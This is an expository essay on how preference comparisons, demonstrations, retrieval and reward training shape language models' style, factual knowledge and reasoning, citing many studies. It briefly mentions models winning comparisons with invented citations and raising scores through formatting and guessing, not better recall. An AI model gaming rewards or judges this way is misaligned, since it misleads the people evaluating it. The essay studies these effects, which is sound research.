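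Controls can only remove the effects of features that someone thought to measure. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone to Arena's list in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. Controls can also remove too much. If longer answers win because they include a useful example, the regression may attribute the example's benefit to length. Arena acknowledges that controlling for sentiment has a similar problem, because a positive tone may go together with better answers.

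Reward models allow a more direct test. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses Arena votes in which the voter chose the shorter of two answers, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would get every pair wrong.

### Copying a style from demonstrations

Demonstrations teach style easily too. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But in targeted tests, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. They had copied ChatGPT's style far better than its accuracy, and the crowd workers often didn't notice that their answers were less accurate.

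Demonstrations also show how much of a feature to use, whereas the comparisons in the bold-headings experiment by Geng and colleagues taught only that more was better. This precision matters most when the goal is to write like a particular person. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that needs only a few samples of someone's writing. DITTO briefly fine-tunes a model on the samples. The model then responds to the same prompts, and DITTO builds comparisons in which the person's text is always preferred to the model's. After training on these comparisons with DPO, the model writes new responses and the cycle repeats. A minority of the pairs compare the person's text with responses from earlier cycles, or later responses with earlier ones.

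Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on Mistral 7B with seven texts from each of 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles. GPT-4 judged which outputs sounded more like the writer. DITTO won 77 per cent of its comparisons with other methods, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts won 65 per cent. Shaikh and colleagues also ran a blind study in which 16 people each supplied four emails and then judged new ones.

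| Method | Win rate in the study with 16 people |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the four emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt written by the participant | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

The direct test of demonstrations against comparisons was much smaller. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also labelled 500 pairs of responses from Mistral. Training Mistral on the 500 labels with DPO did not bring it near the style of the demonstrations. Comparisons worked better when Mistral was fine-tuned on the four demonstrations before generating the pairs, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500 labels. The exact ratio of labels to demonstrations is unreliable because each test used one judge and only 20 pairs of outputs. Because DITTO itself trains on comparisons, the result mainly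 suggests that it is better to ask a person for writing samples than for labels.

### Common and rare styles

The claim that comparisons are best at teaching style holds only for some styles, depending largely on how often the wanted style appears in the samples. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's answers contain a list. In a random pair of answers, exactly one will contain a list 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so about 210 of 500 pairs can show whether a judge likes lists. If a style appears in one answer in a thousand, only about one of 500 pairs can teach it, and the judge picks a winner in the other 499 on other grounds.

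A rare style can still consist of common parts. Someone might want short sentences, no greeting and no closing pleasantries, and each might appear independently in a tenth of the samples. Only one sample in a thousand would have all three, but about 90 of the 500 pairs would differ in any given one. A reward model could learn to score the parts separately, and reinforcement learning could then combine them. This won't work for a turn of phrase that the model never uses. Participants in the DITTO study often changed nearly half of GPT-4's draft when writing their demonstrations, which suggests that its usual emails were far from what they wanted. Fine-tuning on demonstrations first makes the person's style more common in the samples, which would explain why Shaikh and colleagues got more from comparisons afterwards.

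Comparisons can reveal personal taste when the choice is between common styles. Most annotators in Community Alignment preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. They gave each annotator a separate weight for this feature, starting from the average and adjusting it with 1 to 16 of that person's conversations. This slightly improved predictions of the person's other choices, by up to 1.1 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy. When they had only a few conversations, choosing those with the sharpest contrast between lists and paragraphs helped more than choosing at random. They did not train a language model to write for each person.

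## Factual knowledge

A model's samples usually contain a fact it has never learned far less often than an unusual style, so comparisons are even less suited to teaching the fact than the style.

### An unknown seven-digit number

Suppose a museum gives a painting the catalogue number 4816273, and nothing in a model's training data mentions it. There are ten million seven-digit numbers, counting those that start with zero, so specifying this one takes about 23 bits (log₂ 10,000,000), which a single sentence of text can provide.

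A developer who relies on comparisons has to sample guesses from the model. The model has no reason to favour the right number, so only about two in ten million pairs of guesses contain it. In the rest, both guesses are wrong. A judge who looks them up has no grounds for choosing between them, and one who doesn't may pick the guess that sounds more confident. An automatic check of a single guess also provides little information, about 2.5 millionths of a bit on average, because the guess has a one-in-ten-million chance of passing. Comparisons could make the model more honest by teaching it to admit that it doesn't know the number, but it still wouldn't learn what the number is.

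Preference labels can guide a model to an unknown number if they show which of two guesses is closer. Suppose the number is below 10,000,000 and the guesses are 2,500,000 and 7,500,000. If a judge who knows the number picks the first, it must be below 5,000,000. If every new pair splits the remaining range in half, 24 labels are enough. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time would have to supply at least 196. But ordinary sampling doesn't produce guesses that halve the range each time, and many facts, such as surnames, have no useful measure of closeness. The judge also has to know the number already, and could therefore provide it directly instead of comparing guesses.

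The text of a response can also supply the fact. If an expert writes the winning answer, DPO trains on text that contains the fact, so the comparison works partly as a demonstration. It may be a poor demonstration, because DPO often makes even the winning response less likely. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer factual questions. The model soon memorised the training answers when it learned from demonstrations, but with DPO on fixed pairs its accuracy stayed roughly flat, even on the training questions.

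### What it costs to store a fact

A single sentence can state a number, but a model rarely learns it from one reading. To measure how much models can store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies for up to 20 million people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They drew these details at random, so a model couldn't guess them and the information was easy to count, at about 47 bits per person. They then trained models from scratch on the biographies and used each model's accuracy to calculate how many bits it had stored.

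The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the contents of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The catalogue number would occupy about 12 parameters. The repetition is a greater burden than the storage, since a thousand versions of a 20-token sentence add up to 20,000 tokens. A model with plenty of spare capacity can probably learn the fact from fewer versions.

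Junk text in the training data makes models much less efficient at storing useful knowledge. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. When a special marker preceded the useful text, they stored half as much as they did without junk. Real web pages carry a similar marker if the developer leaves the site's name at the top.

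Real models also seem to need parameters for facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on facts that can't be worked out by reasoning, such as the founding years of institutions and the specialities of little-known researchers. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which probably exaggerates the effect of size but doesn't obviously explain the lack of improvement over time.

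### Restating a document in many ways

A company that wants a model to learn its internal documents can't supply a thousand natural versions of each fact. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about 265 articles and short books, which totalled 1.3 million tokens. The model scored 39.5 per cent before training on these texts. Continued pretraining on the originals lowered the score slightly, and training on paraphrases raised it only slowly.

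EntiGraph lists the people, places and ideas in a document and has a language model write about how each pair or group of three is related. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, the new text can state the link between A and C. Training on 455 million tokens generated this way, 350 for each token of the original documents, raised the score to 56.2 per cent. Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each equal gain required more additional text than the last.

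In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to rework each document, for example as a timeline or a set of questions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on obscure facts from Wikipedia, using questions from SimpleQA, a difficult benchmark. Each of the three rewriting methods produced about 4 billion words.

| Training text | Correct answers |
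|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% |

In a sample of 100 questions, every method, including paraphrasing, soon produced text that contained most of the answers. Lin and colleagues think Active Reading did better because its text was more varied.

These results came from a tiny fraction of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many articles, accuracy fell substantially, and they recovered it only by raising the learning rate and mixing in a lot of ordinary pretraining text. To cover all 6 million articles, they generated a trillion tokens and trained on 8 trillion in total, counting repeats and ordinary text. The resulting model answered 23.5 per cent of all SimpleQA questions correctly, up from 7.3 per cent, and nearly matched DeepSeek-V3 (24.9 per cent),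 which has more than 80 times as many parameters. The flat trend Li found therefore probably reflects what developers choose to train small models on, as well as how much those models can hold.

### New facts in demonstrations

Demonstrations can state a fact just as plainly, but they usually come late in training and in small numbers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when demonstrations contain facts the model lacks. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S 170 times, using ten prompts, and called the fact unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer sets with different shares of unknown facts.

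The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than those it could already state. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After that, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it learned. In one run where all the training facts were unknown, the model's score on test questions it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning fell from 95.6 per cent at the early peak to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes. A model trained for 50 passes on well-known facts scored 98.4 per cent.

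Gekhman, Yona and colleagues concluded that models mostly acquire facts in pretraining and learn to use them in fine-tuning, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds. Fine-tuning can still add new facts with little loss of old ones, though. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it 95 per cent of the new facts, but its accuracy on other facts it had known dropped by about 15 points from its peak. They then added a penalty, similar to the KL penalty in RLHF, for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model. With the penalty, the model learned almost as many new facts, and the drop shrank to about 2 points.

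The cause seems to be interference between similar facts. Learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece led the model to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million facts about them.

### Retrieval against training

Retrieval avoids this interference because it doesn't change the model's weights. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) compared retrieval with fine-tuning as ways to give a model a body of text. Yang, Band and colleagues note that, in part of that work, training models based on Llama 2 on paraphrased Wikipedia articles brought no consistent improvement. More varied training text has since narrowed the gap between fine-tuning and retrieval.

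| Questions about | Neither | Training on the facts | Text in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 265 articles and short books | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Obscure facts from Wikipedia | 7.4% | 63.3% | 65.9% |
| Company filings (FinanceBench) | 6.0% | 26.8% | 44.4% |
| Recent news, in two steps | 27% | 55% | 71% |

The first row is from Yang, Band and colleagues, who used a real search system. The system found the right article for 99.6 per cent of questions, so most of the remaining errors came from the model's reading. Adding retrieval to the trained model raised its score to 62.6 per cent. The next two rows are from Lin and colleagues, who gave the model the right documents directly. The gap is widest on the full set of questions about company filings, many of which need calculation or other reasoning as well as a fact.

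The last row is from Raghavendra and colleagues, who collected 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. One was that Miley Cyrus had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. The direct question was who the artist was, and the two-step question was who that artist's father is. They fine-tuned the model on the direct questions, so the two-step questions are the fairer test. The model in this row had already practised multi-step questions about older facts. Without that practice, it scored only 34 per cent on the two-step questions even when retrieval put the news item in its input, so it still had to learn to use the fact.

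Retrieval has drawbacks that accuracy scores don't measure. Lin and colleagues list the storage for the index, the longer inputs and the wait for a search. *FineTuneBench* (2024) reports that models also don't reliably follow retrieved information, especially when it contradicts their pretraining.

### Better recall or new knowledge?

Models sometimes get a question wrong even though they have stored the answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the passage before it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it. Two of the questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis first played.

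GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when they answered without reasoning. The four-question rule is strict, so a user who asks only one question would see fewer failures. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly.

If a model stores so many facts that it fails to recall, a reward might help it produce them without supplying new ones. Yang, Zang and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and a larger model compared each answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows average accuracy across the three models. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and PopQA covers many lesser-known subjects.

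| Training | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| Demonstrations | 26.2% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 25.5% | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 29.7% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 27.1% | 4.3% |

Reinforcement learning helped most on Natural Questions. On PopQA it was only slightly better than demonstrations, and on SimpleQA nothing helped.

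Several checks suggest that the gains came from recall. Yang, Zang and colleagues removed every test question that asked about the same fact as a training question, so the rewards contained no information about the test answers. They also sampled 128 answers to each test question before training. Among the questions from Natural Questions that a model first got wrong, training fixed about 52 per cent of those whose right answer was in 9 to 16 of those samples, but only 6 to 13 per cent of those whose right answer was in none. They also counted a question as solved if any of several samples was right. By this measure, one or two samples after training did as well as 16 or 32 before, but with 256 samples the models did nearly as well before training as after, so training had mostly made answers that were already possible more likely.

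A model can score higher on factual questions by guessing or formatting its answers better, without recalling more facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with rewards for correct trivia answers. The share of its answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 36.5 to 63.6 per cent. When another model first extracted the answer from each response, the share rose only from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent, so much of the first gain came from formatting. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 4.2 points without training on that dataset, while accuracy on SimpleQA rose by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Ma and Hewitt also report that the trained model sometimes seemed just to guess better after brief reasoning.

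Researchers disagree about how far recall can go beyond what a model already produces. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models, so the stored facts couldn't differ. The benefit of reasoning often grew with the number of samples, up to 100, which they take as a sign that reasoning finds answers that are otherwise effectively out of reach. Even replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with repeated filler ("Let me think.") raised its accuracy on a cleaned-up set of SimpleQA questions from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent. Recalling related facts helped more than filler, unless those facts were wrong. So whether an answer counts as out of reach depends on how the model may search for it and how many attempts it gets.

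Researchers also disagree about what holds models back. Calderon and colleagues expect future gains to come less from larger models than from better use of what models already store, while Li finds that size still limits knowledge. Both can be right about the facts they tested. Calderon and colleagues drew theirs from Wikipedia, a common source of pretraining text, whereas many of Li's questions concern researchers with few citations, whose work even the largest open models can't reliably identify.

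Rewards are still not a way to learn the catalogue number. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a right answer only after the model has produced it, which would explain the lack of progress on SimpleQA. But a fact that is very rare in the samples can still be useful for training. In experiments by Yang, Zang and colleagues, questions with no right answer in 128 samples made up about 18 per cent of the training data, yet training on them alone brought 83 per cent of the gain from training on all the data. The model produced some right answers over many further attempts, and the rewards then made those answers common.

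Comparisons should also be able to improve recall if the judge has the correct answers and the model keeps generating new responses to compare. The weak DPO results don't rule this out, because the pairs were fixed in advance. RLHF faces another obstacle, since its reward model can't distinguish a right date from a wrong one unless it has learned the date. These experiments avoided that problem by basing rewards on a reference answer for every question.

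### Rare facts, changing facts and sources

Retrieval is the best way to supply rare facts, provided that a document states them and the search finds that document. Storing rare facts in a model's weights requires restating them many times, and models have trouble recalling the ones they do store. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, the leading models had stored almost as many obscure facts as popular ones, but their recall of the obscure facts was often more than 25 points lower.

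The case for retrieval is even stronger when facts change. If the museum renumbers its paintings, someone can edit the catalogue and the next search will find the new number. A model that learned the old number needs more training, which may disturb its memory of similar facts. Earlier training can also make new facts harder to teach. Raghavendra and colleagues couldn't teach their news events to the finished chat version of Llama 3 8B because it had learned to refuse questions about events after its cutoff, and enough training to overcome the refusals damaged its other behaviour. Deleting a fact from the weights is also difficult, which is one argument for filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining text.

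Pretraining is a better way to teach stable facts that a model uses constantly, since looking up every common word or capital city would be slow. It also lets the model connect facts that no single document mentions together. For example, after training on text generated by EntiGraph, a model could compare one author's articles on dentistry and on the film *Fight Club*, though none of that text discussed both.

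A retrieved passage also gives the model a source to cite, which readers can check. The weights keep no dependable record of where a fact came from. A developer can include the names of sources in the training text, but the model then has to recall both the source and the fact, and may get either wrong. Comparisons can teach a model to add citations if judges prefer answers that have them. But if the judges don't open the sources, an answer with an invented citation can win as easily as one with a real citation.

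## Reasoning and other tasks with checkable results

Suppose a model can attempt ten mathematics problems in either of two ways. A direct method gets seven right. A method that rechecks its work gets all ten right but produces longer answers. Judges who like brevity prefer the direct answer on the seven problems where both are correct, so the direct method wins 70 per cent of the comparisons despite being less accurate. If a reward model can give each method only one score, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the direct method 0.85 points ahead (the natural logarithm of 7/3), and training on that score makes rechecking rarer. A program that checks the final answers would favour rechecking, which gets ten correct answers to the direct method's seven.

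The judges judged all ten problems correctly, but their labels leave out the margin. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice.

### Post-training as an election

Zhao and colleagues study the loss by treating post-training as an election, with questions as the voters and the circuits learned in pretraining as the candidates. In their account, post-training changes only the routing rule, which sorts questions into a limited number of internal categories and picks a circuit for each.

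They build on a 2023 finding that standard RLHF is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Suppose the model in the opening example also has a specialised method that solves only the three hard problems but does so briefly.

| Method | Points on each of seven easy problems | Points on each of three hard problems | Borda total | Correct answers |
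|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Rechecking | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Specialised | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Rechecking is the only method that is always right, but it ranks second on every problem and loses the election. Zhao and colleagues call such a method a compromise candidate.

A better voting rule might rescue rechecking here, but no rule works for every goal. Zhao and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, every combination of pretrained model and training method has some goal for which

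(average value of the best attainable model) / (average value of the trained model) ≥ c · √|S|

where |S| is the number of circuits and c is a constant. The bound requires far more questions than circuits or categories.

The proof constructs a bad case by dividing the questions into k groups, each with a different best circuit, so that every category contains a similar share of each group however the model sorts the questions. Within any category, the trained model must then use at least one of these k circuits with a probability of 1/k or less. In the bad case, answers to the questions for which this neglected circuit is best are much better when the model uses it, while the choice of circuit barely affects answers to the other questions. The sizes of these differences don't change the ranking of circuits for any question, so the comparisons and the trained model stay the same. With 100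 circuits and ten groups, the trained model averages about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best attainable model averages about 0.11, more than five times as much.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) reaches a related result with a shorter argument. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another model has better spelling on a different prompt. A developer who cares most about medicine and a developer who cares most about spelling would prefer the same response to each prompt, so their comparisons are identical. Any algorithm that learns only from those comparisons must therefore pick the wrong model for one of them. This argument shows that comparisons can't always identify the best model, while the theorem by Zhao and colleagues shows how large the loss can be.

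### Do judges penalise rechecking?

The theorem guarantees only that some bad goal exists, possibly one that nobody wants. Zhao and colleagues' realistic example is backtracking, in which a model returns to an earlier step to check or redo it. In their test, Gemini 2.0 Pro classified the vast majority of the backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's answers to ten questions as unnecessary. A model that can't tell when it has made a mistake has to go back over correct steps too in order to revisit enough of the wrong ones.

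They then tested whether a judge would discourage backtracking. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten answers to each of 100 questions, 50 from MATH and 50 from LiveBench, a general benchmark. They kept only the correct answers and paired one that backtracked with one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro chose between them, using either OpenAI's detailed labelling instructions for InstructGPT or a brief request to pick the better solution.

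| Pairs of correct answers | Preferred no backtracking, detailed instructions | Preferred no backtracking, brief instructions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, shortest without backtracking against longest with it | 78% | 94% |
| MATH, shortest of each kind | 72% | 78% |
| LiveBench, shortest without backtracking against longest with it | 52% | 70% |
| LiveBench, shortest of each kind | 56% | 70% |

Length explains part of the preference on MATH, but the judge still preferred the shortest answers without backtracking to the shortest answers with it. The judge was a model, so people might choose differently.

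The test also leaves out the pairs that would favour backtracking, since both answers were always correct. In ordinary preference data, rechecking would sometimes win by correcting a wrong answer. Suppose a judge always prefers a right answer to a wrong one, and chooses the direct answer 78 per cent of the time when both are right. Rechecking then wins most comparisons only if it corrects a wrong answer in more than 36 per cent of them. That could happen on hard problems but not on easy ones, so a developer can reduce the bias by collecting comparisons on problems the model often gets wrong.

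### Ways to recover the margin

The bound describes the worst case, and models can do better if they can tell problems apart. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show in *Select and Improve* that training can teach a model to match methods to problems. They invented an arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers. Some problems required finding the result of several operations on a starting number, which suits working forwards. Others required finding the starting number from the result, which suits working backwards. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on demonstrations of one or both methods, then trained it with rewards for correct answers to longer problems.

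| Methods in the demonstrations | Accuracy before rewards, 2–5 steps | Accuracy after rewards, 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The model that knew both methods had been choosing between them at random, and the rewards taught it which to use for each kind of problem. Comparisons could probably have taught it this too, because the better method for each kind of problem usually wins. But in this task the model can tell from the wording of the question which method is suitable, whereas it often can't tell in advance whether it will make a mistake at a particular step.

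Zhao and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to instruct judges to call a tie unless one response is significantly better. In the opening example, this would produce seven ties and three wins for rechecking. The fix suits tasks where success is nearly all-or-nothing, but it throws away the small differences that matter in a story.

Disagreement among judges might also reveal the margin. Earlier work proved that comparisons are enough if a judge's chance of choosing a response depends on the exponential of its value, as in the usual Bradley–Terry formula. Zhao and colleagues consider a version in which the chance of choosing A is

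u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

where u is the response's value. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give a 90 per cent chance, and so do values of 0.009 and 0.001. The labels then contain no information about how much is at stake on each question, and the loss can grow in proportion to |S| instead of √|S|.

Whitfill and Slocum point out that most datasets have only one label per pair, so nobody can see how often judges disagree about it. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs, but it can't recover a difference in importance that doesn't affect the judges' choices.

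Differences in taste among judges add to the problem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a limit on RLHF that applies even when every judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For example, if there are three or more possible responses and each judge would choose the one they value most over the one they value least 99.3 per cent of the time, the formula in the proof implies that RLHF can't guarantee more than about 29 per cent of the best attainable average value.

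Zhao and colleagues' proposal to add a little cardinal feedback draws on *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019), which studies elections where the organiser can ask voters a few questions about how strongly they feel. The number of questions needed to keep the loss within a constant factor grows with log²|S|. When the number of circuits goes from 100 to 10,000, the number of questions therefore rises only fourfold, while the bound on the loss from comparisons alone rises tenfold. The result assumes that people can answer these questions accurately, but the original worry about asking for scores was that they might not be able to.

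### What automatic checks have achieved

Tülu 3 used automatic checks in 2024 as a final stage after demonstrations and DPO, on mathematics and on instructions with testable requirements.

DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous in January 2025. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) says that the system gave separate rewards for a correct final answer and for the required format, but did not grade the reasoning in between. The model still developed habits of checking and reconsidering its own work, which Gemini 2.0 Pro tended to vote against. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, the version trained without demonstrations, improved from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students.

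*Composition-RL* (2026) later extended these gains by joining existing problems so that solving one depends on solving another. Training on joined pairs greatly improved accuracy on chains of three problems, which the models had not seen in training.

| Model size | Accuracy on chains of three, trained on single problems | Accuracy on chains of three, trained on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
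| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

One likely reason is that a model can rarely get the final answer right if the intermediate one is wrong, so checking the final answer indirectly checks part of the working.

Checking only the final answer gives less assurance about the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer changes when the researchers cut its reasoning short, and whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that the reasoning affects the answer or that another model can derive the answer from it. A developer who wants readers to be able to follow the reasoning has to reward that separately.

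### New abilities or better odds?

A higher score could mean a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

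Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and the second in none. Its average pass@1 rises from 11 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one, so average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

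Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

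Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working for the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. In the same study, demonstrations from a stronger model had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

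A model can lose the ability to solve hard problems during training, partly because it learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain no success 92 per cent of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model and can make its successes on hard problems even less frequent.

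Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that the outcome depends on which problems the training uses. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and reward training did not improve pass@128 on problems in that range, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But when the reward training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 improved on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The improvement reached 42 percentage points.

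However, when Zhang and colleagues put the same arithmetic into an unfamiliar setting, training with rewards did not transfer the skill if pretraining had included little or none of that setting. Very simple examples from that setting were enough for the skill to transfer when they made up 1 per cent of the pretraining data.

A few demonstrations can also help a model solve problems that it rarely or never solved before. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such problems by sampling 256 answers to each one. They chose 20 of them, fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions, and then trained it with rewards. They did this three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while their method raised it by 9.8. The model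 learned reasoning from the solutions that it had not been producing, and training with rewards made it use that reasoning reliably.

It is less clear whether rewards can teach a model to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the opposite for programs that simulate moving objects, with success rates of 60 to 70 per cent on combinations that the model had not practised. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a small Qwen model played Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Its training excluded every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or a longer variant of it, but the model still learned to use that form. The base model could already write such expressions but very rarely did so for the right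 puzzle, even with 512 times the training budget. Learning when to use an expression is a gain in ability, though it could also be called selection.

New strategies have been harder to obtain. Success rates on problems that required them stayed near zero in both *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe*, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues found none in their arithmetic task. But the largest base model Yue and colleagues tested on mathematics had 32 billion parameters, and many of the replies used much smaller ones. These experiments can't establish the limits of the far longer training runs of 2026.

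A gain during reward training doesn't show that the rewards taught the model anything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 models random rewards, which contained no information about which answers were right. They also replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. One model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, its accuracy never exceeded 23 per cent.

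The 68.5 per cent comes from the best of 32 runs, which can't be identified without knowing the right answers. Average gains can be much smaller. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the model on identical responses with identical random rewards. The version from the end of the main pretraining stage gained 0.6 or 2.9 points on average, depending on the source of the responses. The version with further training on a small amount of more carefully chosen text gained 4.5 or 13.7. Random rewards therefore work best on a model that already has most of the skill. This may also explain why Lee and colleagues saw small gains in mathematics when they trained a model to prefer wrong answers. A fair test of any training signal needs a control with uninformative labels.

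### Tasks without an automatic check

No program can decide whether a travel plan is good, but a judge can check parts of it. A rubric lists such parts as separate criteria, each with a weight, and a checklist is a simple rubric of yes-or-no questions. The score is

Σ wⱼzⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a travel plan earns 3 points if its trains exist, 2 if it stays within budget and 1 if it is easy to read. A readable, affordable plan with an imaginary train scores 0.5, and a dull plan with real trains that stays within budget scores 0.83.

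*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the scores of two plans are enough to work out which one wins, but knowing the winner isn't enough to work out which criteria each plan met. Ten yes-or-no criteria can provide up to ten bits of information about a single response, while a comparison of two responses provides one. A rubric can also show how much better one option is than another. In the opening example, if a correct answer earns 0.9 and a short one earns 0.1, rechecking scores 9.0 over the ten problems and the direct method scores 7.3.

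But the result depends on the weights. If brevity had a weight of 0.4 and correctness 0.6, the direct method would win by 8.2 to 6.0. Someone has to choose the weights, and the judge still has to check whether the trains exist.

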